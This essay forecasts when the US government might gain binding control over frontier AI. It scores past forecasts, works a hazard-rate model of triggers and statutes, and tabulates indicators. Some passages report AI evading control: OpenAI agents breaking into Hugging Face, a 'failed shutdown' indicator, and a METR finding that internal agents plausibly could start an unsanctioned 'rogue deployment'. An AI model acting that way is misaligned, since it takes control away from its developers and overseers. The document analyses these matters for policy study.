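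The participants were probably right to discount the tool. The share is highest for megaprojects, partly because in the past few besides governments could pay for them. AI companies have already found the money, as Anthropic's reported $518 billion in computing commitments shows. But the national-security case for a state project doesn't depend on who can pay, and three participants thought a Chinese challenge to the American lead would make such a project more likely.

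Discussion changed the participants' forecasts little. Their first answers accounted for 90% of the variation in their last (an R² of 0.9). R² could also be high if everyone had moved up by the same amount, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that individual revisions were small on average. The average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The clearest change was in the two most skeptical participants, who stayed skeptical but became less certain, widening their intervals from 2–16% to 0–35% and from 0–25% to 1–40%.

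### Why 34% is not a date

The workshop estimated who would build the system if it arrives, not when it will arrive. To get a probability for December 2031, a forecaster must multiply the workshop's 34% by the chance that the capability appears in the United States by then. If that chance were 40%, for illustration, and the 34% still applied, the chance that a government-led project had built the first such system would be 0.40 × 0.34, or about 14%.

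Even this is probably too high, because the participants thought an early arrival would leave the government less time to organize. But it may be too low as an estimate of whether any state project will exist, because a project that finished second would not count. The 34% also doesn't measure the chance of a licensing law or a power to halt training, since a government could have both while private companies built everything.

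Other forecasts of whether a government will build advanced AI first are lower than 34%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 2025 Metaculus forecast of a 13% chance that a government project would produce the first "transformative" AI. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold, listed a 19% chance that the US government would build the first AGI-level system. The three forecasts use different thresholds and conditions, so they don't contradict each other.

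### The 2023 workshop and Biden's order

Metaculus ran a workshop with the Future of Life Institute in 2023, and several of its predictions have since come due. About 20 people took part, but Metaculus reports that only five or six, on average, answered each question. The workshop's prediction that "meaningful" US action was unlikely before 2027 is too vague to score, but some of its numerical predictions can be scored.

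Participants gave a median chance of 15% that by 2026 the United States would require companies to report large training runs. Aldred published the results in May 2023, and the Biden administration's reporting requirement for companies began the following January. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 15% forecast scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72.

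The forecast was a clear miss under the rule used here, which counts measures even if they were later repealed. If only measures in force on the deadline counted, the score would fall to 0.15² = 0.02, because Trump had ended the duty by January 2026.

The workshop's forecasts of stronger measures look better. Participants gave a 15% chance that there would be limits on computing power by 2027, and a 7% chance that there would be restrictions on AI models' access to their own programming interfaces by then. Neither existed in December 2026. They also gave a 50% chance that, before 2027, three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit to constrain development or deployment. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 seem to meet that description, though a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

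Its most useful forecast is hard to check. Participants gave limits on computing power by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first and 10% if it didn't. Only one of those cases can happen, so nobody can compare them to see whether a catastrophe triples the chance. A forecaster could test the idea only across many such questions. Participants also gave a moderate catastrophe by 2030 an 80% chance, so their low numbers for policy did not come from expecting a decade without one.

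### Crowds and markets on a federal law

The RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts from a trained crowd, along with their reasons. According to its *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd's consensus probability that a substantive federal AI statute would pass before 2026 was about 4% on May 1, 2025. The final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. That last forecast is weak evidence of skill because, if the chance had been spread evenly over the year, the passage of time alone would have reduced 4% in May to about 0.3% by mid-December. The May forecast, with a Brier score of 0.0016, is better evidence.

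Other crowds also thought a federal AI law was unlikely. In January 2025, four forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance to *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, and in December a Robinhood contract that would pay a dollar if such a law passed cost one cent. These successes all concern the same year, in which Congress passed no such law, so together they are little more evidence of skill than one correct forecast. A crowd that gave federal legislation a 3% chance every year would also score well until a law passed.

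Several similar questions covered 2026. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew the most forecasters, and Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* copied it for play money. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reports an early price for Kalshi's contract on a statute. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* is a similar real-money contract, and Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* concerns a law that would override state AI rules.

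| Event | Source | Date | Size | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law or order with a new safety requirement, 2026 | Metaculus | July 26, 2026 | 820 forecasters | 21% |
| The same | Manifold | May 2026 | 34 traders | 26% |
| Law restricting products that use language models, 2026 | Solflare | March 2026 | Not comparable | 32% |
| The same | ClearMarket | June 3, 2026 | $7,100 traded in all | 17% |
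| AI safety law, 2026 | Polymarket | May 2026 | $98,190 traded in all | 30% |
| Law overriding state AI rules by January 3, 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | 13 traders | 24% |

With a few weeks of the year left, none of these events had happened. The executive orders of June and September did not impose safety requirements on companies, and Congress had not sent the president a frontier AI bill.

Kalshi's price may be weak evidence because the market is small. It fell from 32% in March to 17% by June 3, while the passage of time alone would have lowered it to about 25%. The extra drop might reflect news from Washington, but ClearMarket recorded only $31 of trading in the previous day, so it might equally reflect one person's trades.

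Metaculus' 820 forecasters are a better guide. The reasons listed beside their forecast include a "watered down" executive order, which made a qualifying measure less likely, and a report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release, which made one more likely. A request would not count as a requirement, but it shows that the administration is willing to interfere.

Fewer crowd forecasts look beyond 2026. In August 2025, 72 people on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have a veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. This question is close to stage 4 and is the best match for the shorter window. In April 2025, however, play-money traders on Manifold gave a 50% chance that the United States would require a license to develop frontier models by 2028. A government that can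 refuse a license can keep a model from being deployed, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. On the same list, traders gave only a 16% chance to a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration by the end of 2027, although some agency would have to issue the licenses.

### Nationalization markets

The nationalization forecasts are much higher but have much less support. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a 75% chance of soft nationalization of some frontier company before 2030 and a 40% chance of hard nationalization, based on forecasts from two people.

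Their numbers also contain a probable mistake. For soft nationalization they gave 25% each to OpenAI and xAI, 22% to Anthropic, 12% to Google DeepMind and 34% to any other frontier firm. If these five chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 × 0.66 = 75%,

which is the number on the page. But they are unlikely to be independent. A war or a disaster that led the government to take control of OpenAI would make it more likely to take control of Anthropic as well. When events tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower, and in the extreme case it would be only 34%.

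AI Digest lists two more forecasts of this kind, whose dates can only be estimated from their order on a timeline. One gives a 19% chance that the US government takes control of Anthropic or its major technologies by about January 2030. The other gives a 65% chance that the United States or Britain nationalizes a frontier laboratory by about the mid-2030s. The IAPS participants gave nationalization a 4% chance. They used a far narrower definition, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A forecaster who has to choose between the groups should prefer the one that had to write down its reasons.

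### What the foreign-policy experts were asked

The largest expert survey contains almost nothing on when governments will take up control of frontier AI. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports its 362 responses, which the Council on Foreign Relations collected between April 30 and June 16, 2026. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to have low coherence in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

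CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, defines full coherence as all major countries following common, enforced rules. If the United States, China and the European Union each passed strict but incompatible laws, governance would be fragmented even though each could be at stage 4. The experts' pessimism about coherence is therefore no evidence against the United States passing a binding law.

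The summary also overstates one finding. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents call a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents rated how much each of several events would shift governance if it occurred within three years; they were not asked which trigger was most likely. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, and a binding treaty scored equally well. The result supports the 2023 workshop's view that incidents matter, but it does not show how soon one will come or what Congress would do next.

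Most respondents were members of the Council or its partner network, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America. While 73% rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, only 39% said the same about AI. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

AI Digest's June timeline gave a more specific forecast of an incident, a 25% chance that AI disrupts a major payment system by the end of 2027. That is close to the kind of cyber incident most likely to prompt governments to intervene, though this forecast also predates the Hugging Face attack.

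### Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* so far

Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* can't be fully scored yet, because most of their dates fall in 2027 and 2028. Both predicted that political attention would rise sharply around now, and it has. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026, four months before *AI 2027* has AI becoming the administration's second priority, in February 2027.

The forecasters deserve only modest credit for this, because the subject was already on the agenda. Biden had signed his executive order on AI before either work appeared. Aschenbrenner also predicted a somber mood in Washington, which fits some senators but not the president.

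The harder part of both forecasts is predicting what attention leads to. The frightening events that Aschenbrenner expected came in 2026, but they led to voluntary arrangements and one temporary restriction, not to a national project. In *AI 2027*, the leading company and the Defense Department grow steadily closer, but in reality the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, though other parts of the government kept working with the company.

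The period in which Aschenbrenner predicted a government project has barely begun, and the US government has not announced one. The oversight committee in *AI 2027* is not due until October 2027. The writers' median dates were later than the story's, so a committee in 2029 would fit their beliefs better than the title suggests.

### The verdict at each stage

Whether forecasters have expected too much of the government or too little depends on the stage.

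| Stage | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% that AI becomes a central issue in the midterms (AI Digest, June 2026) | Happened if data centers count as AI, doubtful if they don't |
| 2 | 50% for a joint commitment by three large laboratories before 2027 (Metaculus, 2023) | Happened in May 2024, on a natural reading |
| 3 | 15% for compulsory reports on training runs by 2026 (Metaculus, 2023) | Happened in January 2024 and lasted a year |
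| 3 or higher, by statute | 4% for a federal law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, May 2025) | Did not happen |
| 4 | 15% for limits on computing power by 2027 (Metaculus, 2023) | Had not happened, with weeks left |
| 4 | 10% for a formal veto over deployment before 2028 (Metaculus, August 2025) | Open |
| 5 | Officials join a company's oversight committee in October 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Open |
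| 6 | A government AGI project between late 2026 and 2028 (Aschenbrenner) | Open, with no project announced |

Critics can cite the missing national project as evidence that forecasters exaggerate, or Biden's order as evidence that they are complacent. The one clear miss concerned an executive measure, which a president could impose without Congress, while the clear successes concerned statutes. One miss by half a dozen people doesn't establish a pattern, but it is consistent with the lags, which suggest that a willing president can act within a year while Congress usually can't.

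### Which forecasts to use

Crowds are best at forecasting specific events in the near future. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked within this limit by breaking large scenarios about AI and US-China relations into measurable questions for a crowd to forecast, such as the size of Defense Department grants for AI. The same approach suits frontier AI. A crowd can usefully forecast whether the FRONTIER Act will get a committee vote by June, but its forecast of whether the state will control AI in 2031 would be much less useful.

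Metaculus' 10% forecast for a formal veto deserves the most weight as a starting point for estimating the chance of binding rules by December 2028. It concerns nearly the right power, draws on 72 forecasters and specifies a date. It is also the most out of date of the useful forecasts. Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the Democratic victory in both chambers have all come since August 2025 and should raise the estimate, though Trump can still veto a bill until the question closes. Metaculus' 21% forecast for 2026 draws on more forecasters but covers less than half a year, and an executive order could have met its criteria.

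The IAPS result is the best starting point for forecasting a state-led project because the definitions, reasons and disagreements behind it are published. It needs to be combined with a separate forecast of when the capability arrives, and any estimate based on it should reflect its wide interval.

Small markets deserve very little weight, and several that agree may share a source. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question resolves however Metaculus does, so its traders have an incentive to copy the Metaculus forecast too. AI Digest takes its numbers from both sites, so averaging all three would mostly count the same opinions again. The scenarios by Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team are more useful for the possible order of events than for their dates, and so far the order has been only partly right.

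## Combining the estimates into probabilities for two and five years

Estimates of how often triggers occur, how likely Congress is to respond and how long it takes to do so can be combined into a probability for each deadline. The example here is the United States reaching stage 4 by statute, meaning that a federal law in force lets the government block the training or release of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would qualify if it passed with its emergency power intact, but another improvised restriction like the one on Fable 5 would not, because it would rest on older law. All the inputs below are round numbers chosen to illustrate the calculation.

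### From triggers to a probability

Suppose triggers occur at random at an average rate of r a year. Each leads to the statute with probability p, and the statute takes effect L years after its trigger. Successful triggers then occur at a rate of r × p a year. A trigger in the last L years before the deadline comes too late, so for a deadline T years away the expected number of successful triggers is r × p × (T − L). If triggers are independent, the chance of having none is e to the power of minus that number. The chance of a statute by year T is therefore

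1 − exp(−r × p × (T − L))

| Input | Illustrative value | Earlier finding that would inform it |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 a year | The incidents of 2026, with the summer's failures counted as one |
| p | 0.2 | Five of nine past shocks led to a law within two years, but that sample favors successes and none of the five laws faced a veto |
| L | 0.5 years | The five quick laws took ten months or more, but Congress already has AI bills drafted, and an emergency power need not wait for new rules |

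For December 2028, two years away, the expected number of successful triggers is 1 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and the chance of a statute is 1 − e^(−0.3) = 26%. For December 2031 the expected number is 0.9 and the chance is 59%.

Both r and p must be based on the same definition of a trigger. AI Digest's 25% chance of a major payment disruption by the end of 2027, for example, implies about 0.19 such events a year. Someone who counts only events that serious needs an r far below 1, but can justify a p well above 0.2. Taking r from a loose definition and p from a strict one would make the resulting probability too high.

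The formula also leaves out triggers that have already happened. Congress might still pass a law because of the Hugging Face attack. If the chance of that were 5%, the two-year figure would rise to 1 − 0.95 × 0.74 = 30%, and the five-year figure to 61%.

### A new president in January 2029

A constant p is unrealistic because President Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. We assume p is 0.1 until then and 0.3 afterwards, and treat January 2029 as the end of year two.

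There is good reason for a low probability at first. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on the core ideas of a final bill, much as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found in September. Even people who want federal rules may oppose a particular bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act came, the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrides so many state laws.

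A compromise with the White House might not make this statute more likely either. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the administration's March framework. That framework covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but doesn't include a power to block models. A deal on those terms would make an AI law more likely, but not one with that power.

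Support for AI legislation among some lawmakers and business leaders could still raise p or shorten L, though it doesn't remove the veto. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to brief Congress quickly after AI incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

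With p at 0.1, the expected number of successful triggers by December 2028 is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, which gives a 14% chance. The next three years add 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, bringing the total by December 2031 to 1.05 and the chance to 65%. Here p depends on the date the statute would take effect, because it matters who is president when Congress finishes the bill. If p depended on the date of the trigger instead, the five-year chance would be 61%.

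The change of president mainly affects when a statute comes. If p were 0.25 after January 2029, the five-year chance would be 59%, the same as with a constant p of 0.2, but the two-year chance would still be 14%, compared with 26% for the constant p. Two forecasters could therefore give the same probability for December 2031 but differ by a factor of almost two for December 2028.

The later p also depends on who wins the election. Suppose p is equally likely to stay at 0.1 or rise to 0.5. The five-year chance is 36% in the first case and 81% in the second, for an average of 59%. Putting the average p of 0.3 into the formula gives 65%, which is too high, because raising p adds less when a statute is already likely. Calculating each outcome separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

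### Which input matters most

The table returns to a constant p and changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | By December 2028 | By December 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, p = 0.2, L = 6 months | 26% | 59% |
| r = 0.5 | 14% | 36% |
| r = 2 | 45% | 83% |
| p = 0.05 | 7% | 20% |
| p = 0.4 | 45% | 83% |
| L = 10 months | 21% | 57% |
| L = 17 months | 11% | 51% |

The formula multiplies r and p, so doubling either has the same effect. In practice p matters most, because it is the most uncertain. A reasonable person could put it at 0.05 because of the veto, which gives a five-year probability of 20%, or at 0.4 because of the midterm elections, which gives 83%.

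A lag of seventeen months uses up most of the two-year window but makes little difference over five years. A forecaster with a day for research would therefore learn more by studying which Republican senators might vote for a bill than by refining the dates of triggers.

The formula can't settle a disagreement about p. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models that predict when AGI will arrive. The models' results are highly sensitive to the inputs, and the calculation may do little to change the views of people who start with different beliefs about those inputs.

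### A government-led project

The simplest estimate for stage 6 is the IAPS workshop's 34% multiplied by the chance that AI able to speed up AI research tenfold arrives in the United States by the deadline. If we use the earlier estimates of capability dates as a guide and put that chance at 15% for December 2028 and 55% for December 2031, the results are 5% and 19%.

The conditional chance should be lower for an early arrival, because participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop thought an early arrival would make a government project less likely. Suppose the chance is 11% for an arrival by December 2028, which is the bottom of the workshop's average interval, and 25% for an arrival in the following three years. The two-year figure is then 0.15 × 0.11, or about 2%. The later arrivals add 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, which brings the five-year figure to about 12%.

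This only approximates stage 6, because a project still training its model in December 2031 would have reached the stage but wouldn't be counted in the estimate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also think the uncertainty could be wider than the workshop's interval of 11–61%, since they know of only two studies that support the accuracy of the Delphi method over such long periods.

### Triggers that share a cause

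The hazard formula assumes independent triggers, but AI incidents seem to come in waves. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before August 24. Counting these separately would suggest an r of at least 4, and with p at 0.2 the chance of a statute within two years would be 70%. But Congress would probably respond to the wave as a whole, so the four announcements together offer only one chance of a law.

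A single bill can have several causes. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, Representative Ted Lieu cited both OpenAI's hack and the White House's recent clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models. A simple check is to count incidents within three months of one another as one trigger and recalculate. If the result changes much, r is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

Wrongly assuming that events are independent makes at least one success look too likely in the hazard formula, but it can also make two events together look too unlikely. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died. A pediatrician multiplied the chance of one unexplained infant death, about one in 8,500, by itself and told the court that two such deaths had a chance of about one in 73 million. If the children shared a medical risk, a second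 death would be much more likely after the first. Clark was convicted in 1999, and her conviction was overturned in 2003.

### Pauses and severe events

Companies' own pauses may lower r. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every frontier company stopped work for six weeks a year, and no incidents happened during those weeks, r would fall from 1 to about 0.88 and the two-year chance from 26% to 23%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because models already in use could still cause incidents.

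Pauses may also come with lobbying that raises p. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI has lobbied for mandatory national safety requirements and has said it would support global standards even if they slowed AI progress. A forecaster can check the effect on r by counting incidents per month of frontier training and use, rather than per calendar year. The effect on p needs a separate estimate.

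Published forecasts of government control may change behavior, as Sarma and colleagues point out about AGI forecasts. A company that believes a 65% forecast may negotiate a mild statute now, and a senator who believes a 14% forecast may work on another bill instead.

A single severe event could change p for every later trigger. Bullock describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had dismissed national-security concerns about AI for months, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Mythos harmed nobody, so an event that killed people could have a much larger effect.

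A forecaster can allow for this by giving severe events their own rate. One possible threshold comes from the FRONTIER Act, which defines catastrophic risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Suppose ordinary triggers occur once a year with p = 0.05, and events above that threshold occur once a decade with p = 0.6. The combined rate is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 successful triggers a year, which gives a 15% chance by December 2028. More than half of that rate comes from severe events, which would probably not happen within two years, so the forecaster should also publish separate probabilities for futures with and without a severe event.

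### Long chains and long lists

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can push an estimate too low. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied at most 25%. Trump's early victories were evidence that Silver's estimates for the later stages were too low.

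A forecaster could make the same mistake with the statute. Suppose it needs seven steps: a hearing, a committee vote, passage in the House, 60 votes in the Senate, agreement between the chambers, the president's signature and surviving any court challenge. At 70% each, p would be 0.7⁷ = 8%. But a disaster that persuaded 60 senators would probably also make the president more willing to sign. The forecaster should estimate each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then compare the result with a direct estimate of p. The article quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply stages, which goes too far. Multiplying two probabilities, as in the stage 6 estimate, is manageable if the second is conditional on the first.

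*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, listing many routes to an event and so overestimating its probability. Crowell & Moring describe five proposals that could restrict models: the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence, a similar framework from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, and Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill on self-improving AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. But the same president could veto all five, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 10%, as with the nationalization forecasts.

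### Stages that governments skip

A forecaster who assumes that binding disclosure must come first will miss some routes to stage 4. Suppose stage 3 has a 30% chance of happening by December 2028 and, if it happens, a 30% chance of leading to stage 4 by then. That route contributes 9%. If there is a 7% chance that a power to block models arrives even when no disclosure law does, the direct route adds 0.7 × 0.07, or about 5%, for a total of about 14%.

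A forecaster can check the estimates by listing every combination of stages and making sure that the probabilities add up to 100%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney similarly checked their workshop's answers by comparing each participant's overall forecast with the sum of that person's forecasts for the five kinds of government project. Seven of the eleven overall forecasts matched the sum exactly, three were off by one percentage point, and one was off by eight.

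### Comparison with outside forecasts

Outside forecasts have different deadlines, so a forecaster has to convert each one to a yearly rate before comparing them. If a forecast gives probability P over t years, the rate is −ln(1 − P) / t. The table applies each rate to the two-year and five-year windows, assuming it stays constant from December 2026.

Miller (2026) reports a Polymarket price in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. Manifold has a play-money question titled *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*.

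| Forecast | Original chance | Yearly rate | By December 2028 | By December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal veto over deployment before 2028 (Metaculus, August 2025) | 10% | 0.04 | 8% | 20% |
| Substantive AI statute before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, May 2025) | 4% | 0.06 | 11% | 26% |
| AI safety law in 2026 (Miller, May 2026) | 13% | 0.24 | 38% | 69% |
| License required by 2028 (*Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, February 2026) | 49% | 0.36 | 51% | 83% |
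| Worked example with a new president in 2029 | | 0.1, then 0.3 | 14% | 65% |

The last two outside forecasts deserve little weight. Polymarket's price fell from 28% in an earlier copy of its page to 13% by May 30, while the total traded rose by only about $1,000 from $98,173. Manifold's 49% also looks high compared with Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), where 43 forecasters gave a 10% chance of such a requirement before 2026, even though a California law would have counted.

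The example's two-year estimate of 14% is a little above the first two forecasts, which is reasonable after Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the Democratic victories. The five-year estimate of 65% is much harder to defend because it requires a yearly rate after January 2029 about seven times the rate implied by Metaculus. That rate might be reasonable under a president who wanted binding rules, but a forecaster who doesn't know who will win should probably use a lower one. Setting p to 0.15 after January 2029 lowers the five-year estimate to 45%.

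## Indicators that would change the assessment

The worked example gives a 14% chance that by December 2028 a federal statute will let the government block a frontier model. That estimate will need changing as evidence comes in. It is better to choose the indicators beforehand, because forecasters who decide what counts after reading the news tend to read it as confirming what they already thought.

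### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator is published regularly, has a threshold that the forecaster has already set, and is much more likely to reach that threshold if state action is near than if it isn't.

Few measures of AI progress appear on a regular schedule. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR updates its best-known chart only periodically and may skip some models because its capacity is limited, so a missing measurement is no evidence of slow progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a single investigation. Anthropic could redact it, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers could compare any second edition with the first.

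OpenAI comes closer to publishing a regular series of indicators. Its *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents complete real research tasks, updating its September figures after two months. OpenAI also argues that the law should require all laboratories to publish such indicators.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows how hard it is to set a precise level for an indicator. The July 2026 version, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs. The factor of two is definite, but "expect" and "plausible" let the company judge whether the threshold has been met. A forecaster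 would do better to wait until an outsider has measured a doubling.

The last condition rules out most news. Worried senators give speeches every month, whether or not a law is coming. A Republican committee chair scheduling a vote against the president's wishes is better evidence, because that would rarely happen if the bill had little chance of passing.

### RAND's triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, advise decision-makers to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider their plans. Their two examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume advanced AI is far off.

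They also match each kind of policy to its own evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed effects such as lost jobs, provided the means of delivering it already exist. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. For regular monitoring they propose five domains:

- reasoning, through tests that reward generalization and not memory;
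- automation of AI research, through the share of tasks AI does and its contribution to new research directions;
- economic use, through productivity and adoption beyond pilot projects;
- investment in computing power, through the cost of training runs and whether larger ones still bring gains;
- sensitive capabilities such as cyber attack, through tests that government agencies assess.

These events are reasons to rethink a plan and don't predict what officials will do. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating them as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. Models have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these. None of the five domains covers Congress, the president or the courts, so someone forecasting state action has to add them.

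The framework also goes out of date quickly. Early in 2026 Sarma and colleagues judged that models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own, but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They say annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

### Indicators from the 2023 workshop

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, how many developers were at the frontier, and how far companies and countries cooperated. Experts named the developments that would make each world more likely and ranked them by importance. For the top twenty or so, the organizers identified relevant US policies and joint actions by laboratories, and wrote forecasting questions about them.

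One group wrote a story in which a pause in AI development lasts. In the story, terrorists use a GPT-5-level model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries, and some of the victims resign. An Interpol task force traces the campaign to AI. The United States then leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and China complies because its chip supply depends on doing so.

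Possible indicators in the story include politicians among the victims, an investigation independent of the developer, and a draft treaty that specifies a number. They are more useful separately because the whole sequence is less likely than any one of its parts.

The group's background assumptions have only partly held. GPT-5 arrived in 2025, as the group assumed, but this is not evidence for a pause because it could have happened in any of the four worlds. The group also assumed that controls on chip exports to China would keep getting stricter, but the Commerce Department has approved large chip sales to Chinese buyers, which counts against this route to a treaty.

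### Indicators and the levels that count

In the table, "sooner" and "later" refer to when a government would gain a statutory power to block models (stage 4), unless the entry names another stage. Warning time is the likely interval between the indicator and the government's action. The levels and times are judgments, chosen so that two readers could agree on whether an indicator had appeared.

| Indicator and source | Level that counts | Direction | Warning time | Likely false alarm |
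|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research acceleration, from an outside evaluator such as METR | Progress at three times the 2024–25 rate at one company, or twice at two | Sooner | One to two years | A company is catching up with its rivals |
| AI's judgment, from METR's open-ended tests | METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful | Sooner | Two years or more | One lucky design among many |
| Harm to outsiders, from a public investigator | AI agents interrupt a payment, power or hospital service for a day | Sooner | Weeks for an order, ten months or more for a law | Human hackers did most of the work |
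| Failed shutdown, from the developer or an evaluator | Agents are still running a day after their developer tried to stop them | Sooner | The same | The press reports a staged test as an escape |
| Withheld model, from the developer | A second company withholds a finished model for 90 days, and officials help decide who gets it | Sooner | Six to twelve months | Marketing, or a shortage of chips |
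| Joint pause, from company statements | Three developers stop frontier training for three months, and outsiders confirm it | Later, unless they ask Congress to make it binding | Six to twelve months | A technical delay presented as caution |
| Budget of the federal testing office, from the spending law | $80 million a year | Slightly sooner | A year | The money is for ordinary standards work |
| Defense Production Act, from federal orders | An order to a frontier developer about its models | Sooner for stages 3 and 5 | Weeks or none | An order about electricity or chips |
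| Committee vote, from congressional records | A bill with a power to block passes with a third of the committee's Republicans | Sooner | Three to twelve months | The bill never reaches the floor |
| Defense bill, from the two chambers' texts | Both versions put a binding duty on developers | Sooner, mainly for stage 3 | Two to five months | Negotiators drop the clause |
| President's position, from formal statements | Written support for compulsory testing | Sooner | Weeks to months | An offhand remark |
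| Chinese advance, from an outside evaluator | A Chinese model matches the best American one on cyber tests within three months of its release | Sooner for stages 5 and 6, later for stage 4 | Months | A developer tuned the model to the tests |
| US-China dialogue, from both governments | Both publish the same text, with a way to check compliance | Sooner | One to two years | Two statements that differ |
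| Capability plateau, from OpenAI | Below 50% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2027 | Later | A year | Researchers are setting harder tasks |
| Public attention, from a repeated poll | Fewer than half say AI is advancing too quickly, twice in a row | Later | Six to twelve months | Another crisis briefly displaces AI |
| Voluntary system, from the accord's auditors | For a year, all six signatories publish audits and auditors confirm repairs | Later | A year | Good luck, or hidden incidents |
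| Court ruling, from a federal appeals court | The government loses a case about its power over a developer or model | Later for orders, perhaps sooner for statutes | Months | A higher court reverses it |
| Economic downturn, from company accounts | Two developers cut planned computing spending by a quarter | Later for stage 4, perhaps sooner for stage 6 | Six to eighteen months | Cheaper chips |

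The threshold for research acceleration is three because METR's range already runs from 1.3 to 3, so another estimate of two would add little. Judgment has a clearer baseline. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's fourth-quarter results, published on November 20. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A first useful design would be evidence that skill is spreading beyond work that a computer can check.

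Among incidents, only an actual failure to shut agents down should change the assessment, because Washington has already reacted mildly to a finding that AI could escape control. The finding is in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarizes a study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without people's knowledge.

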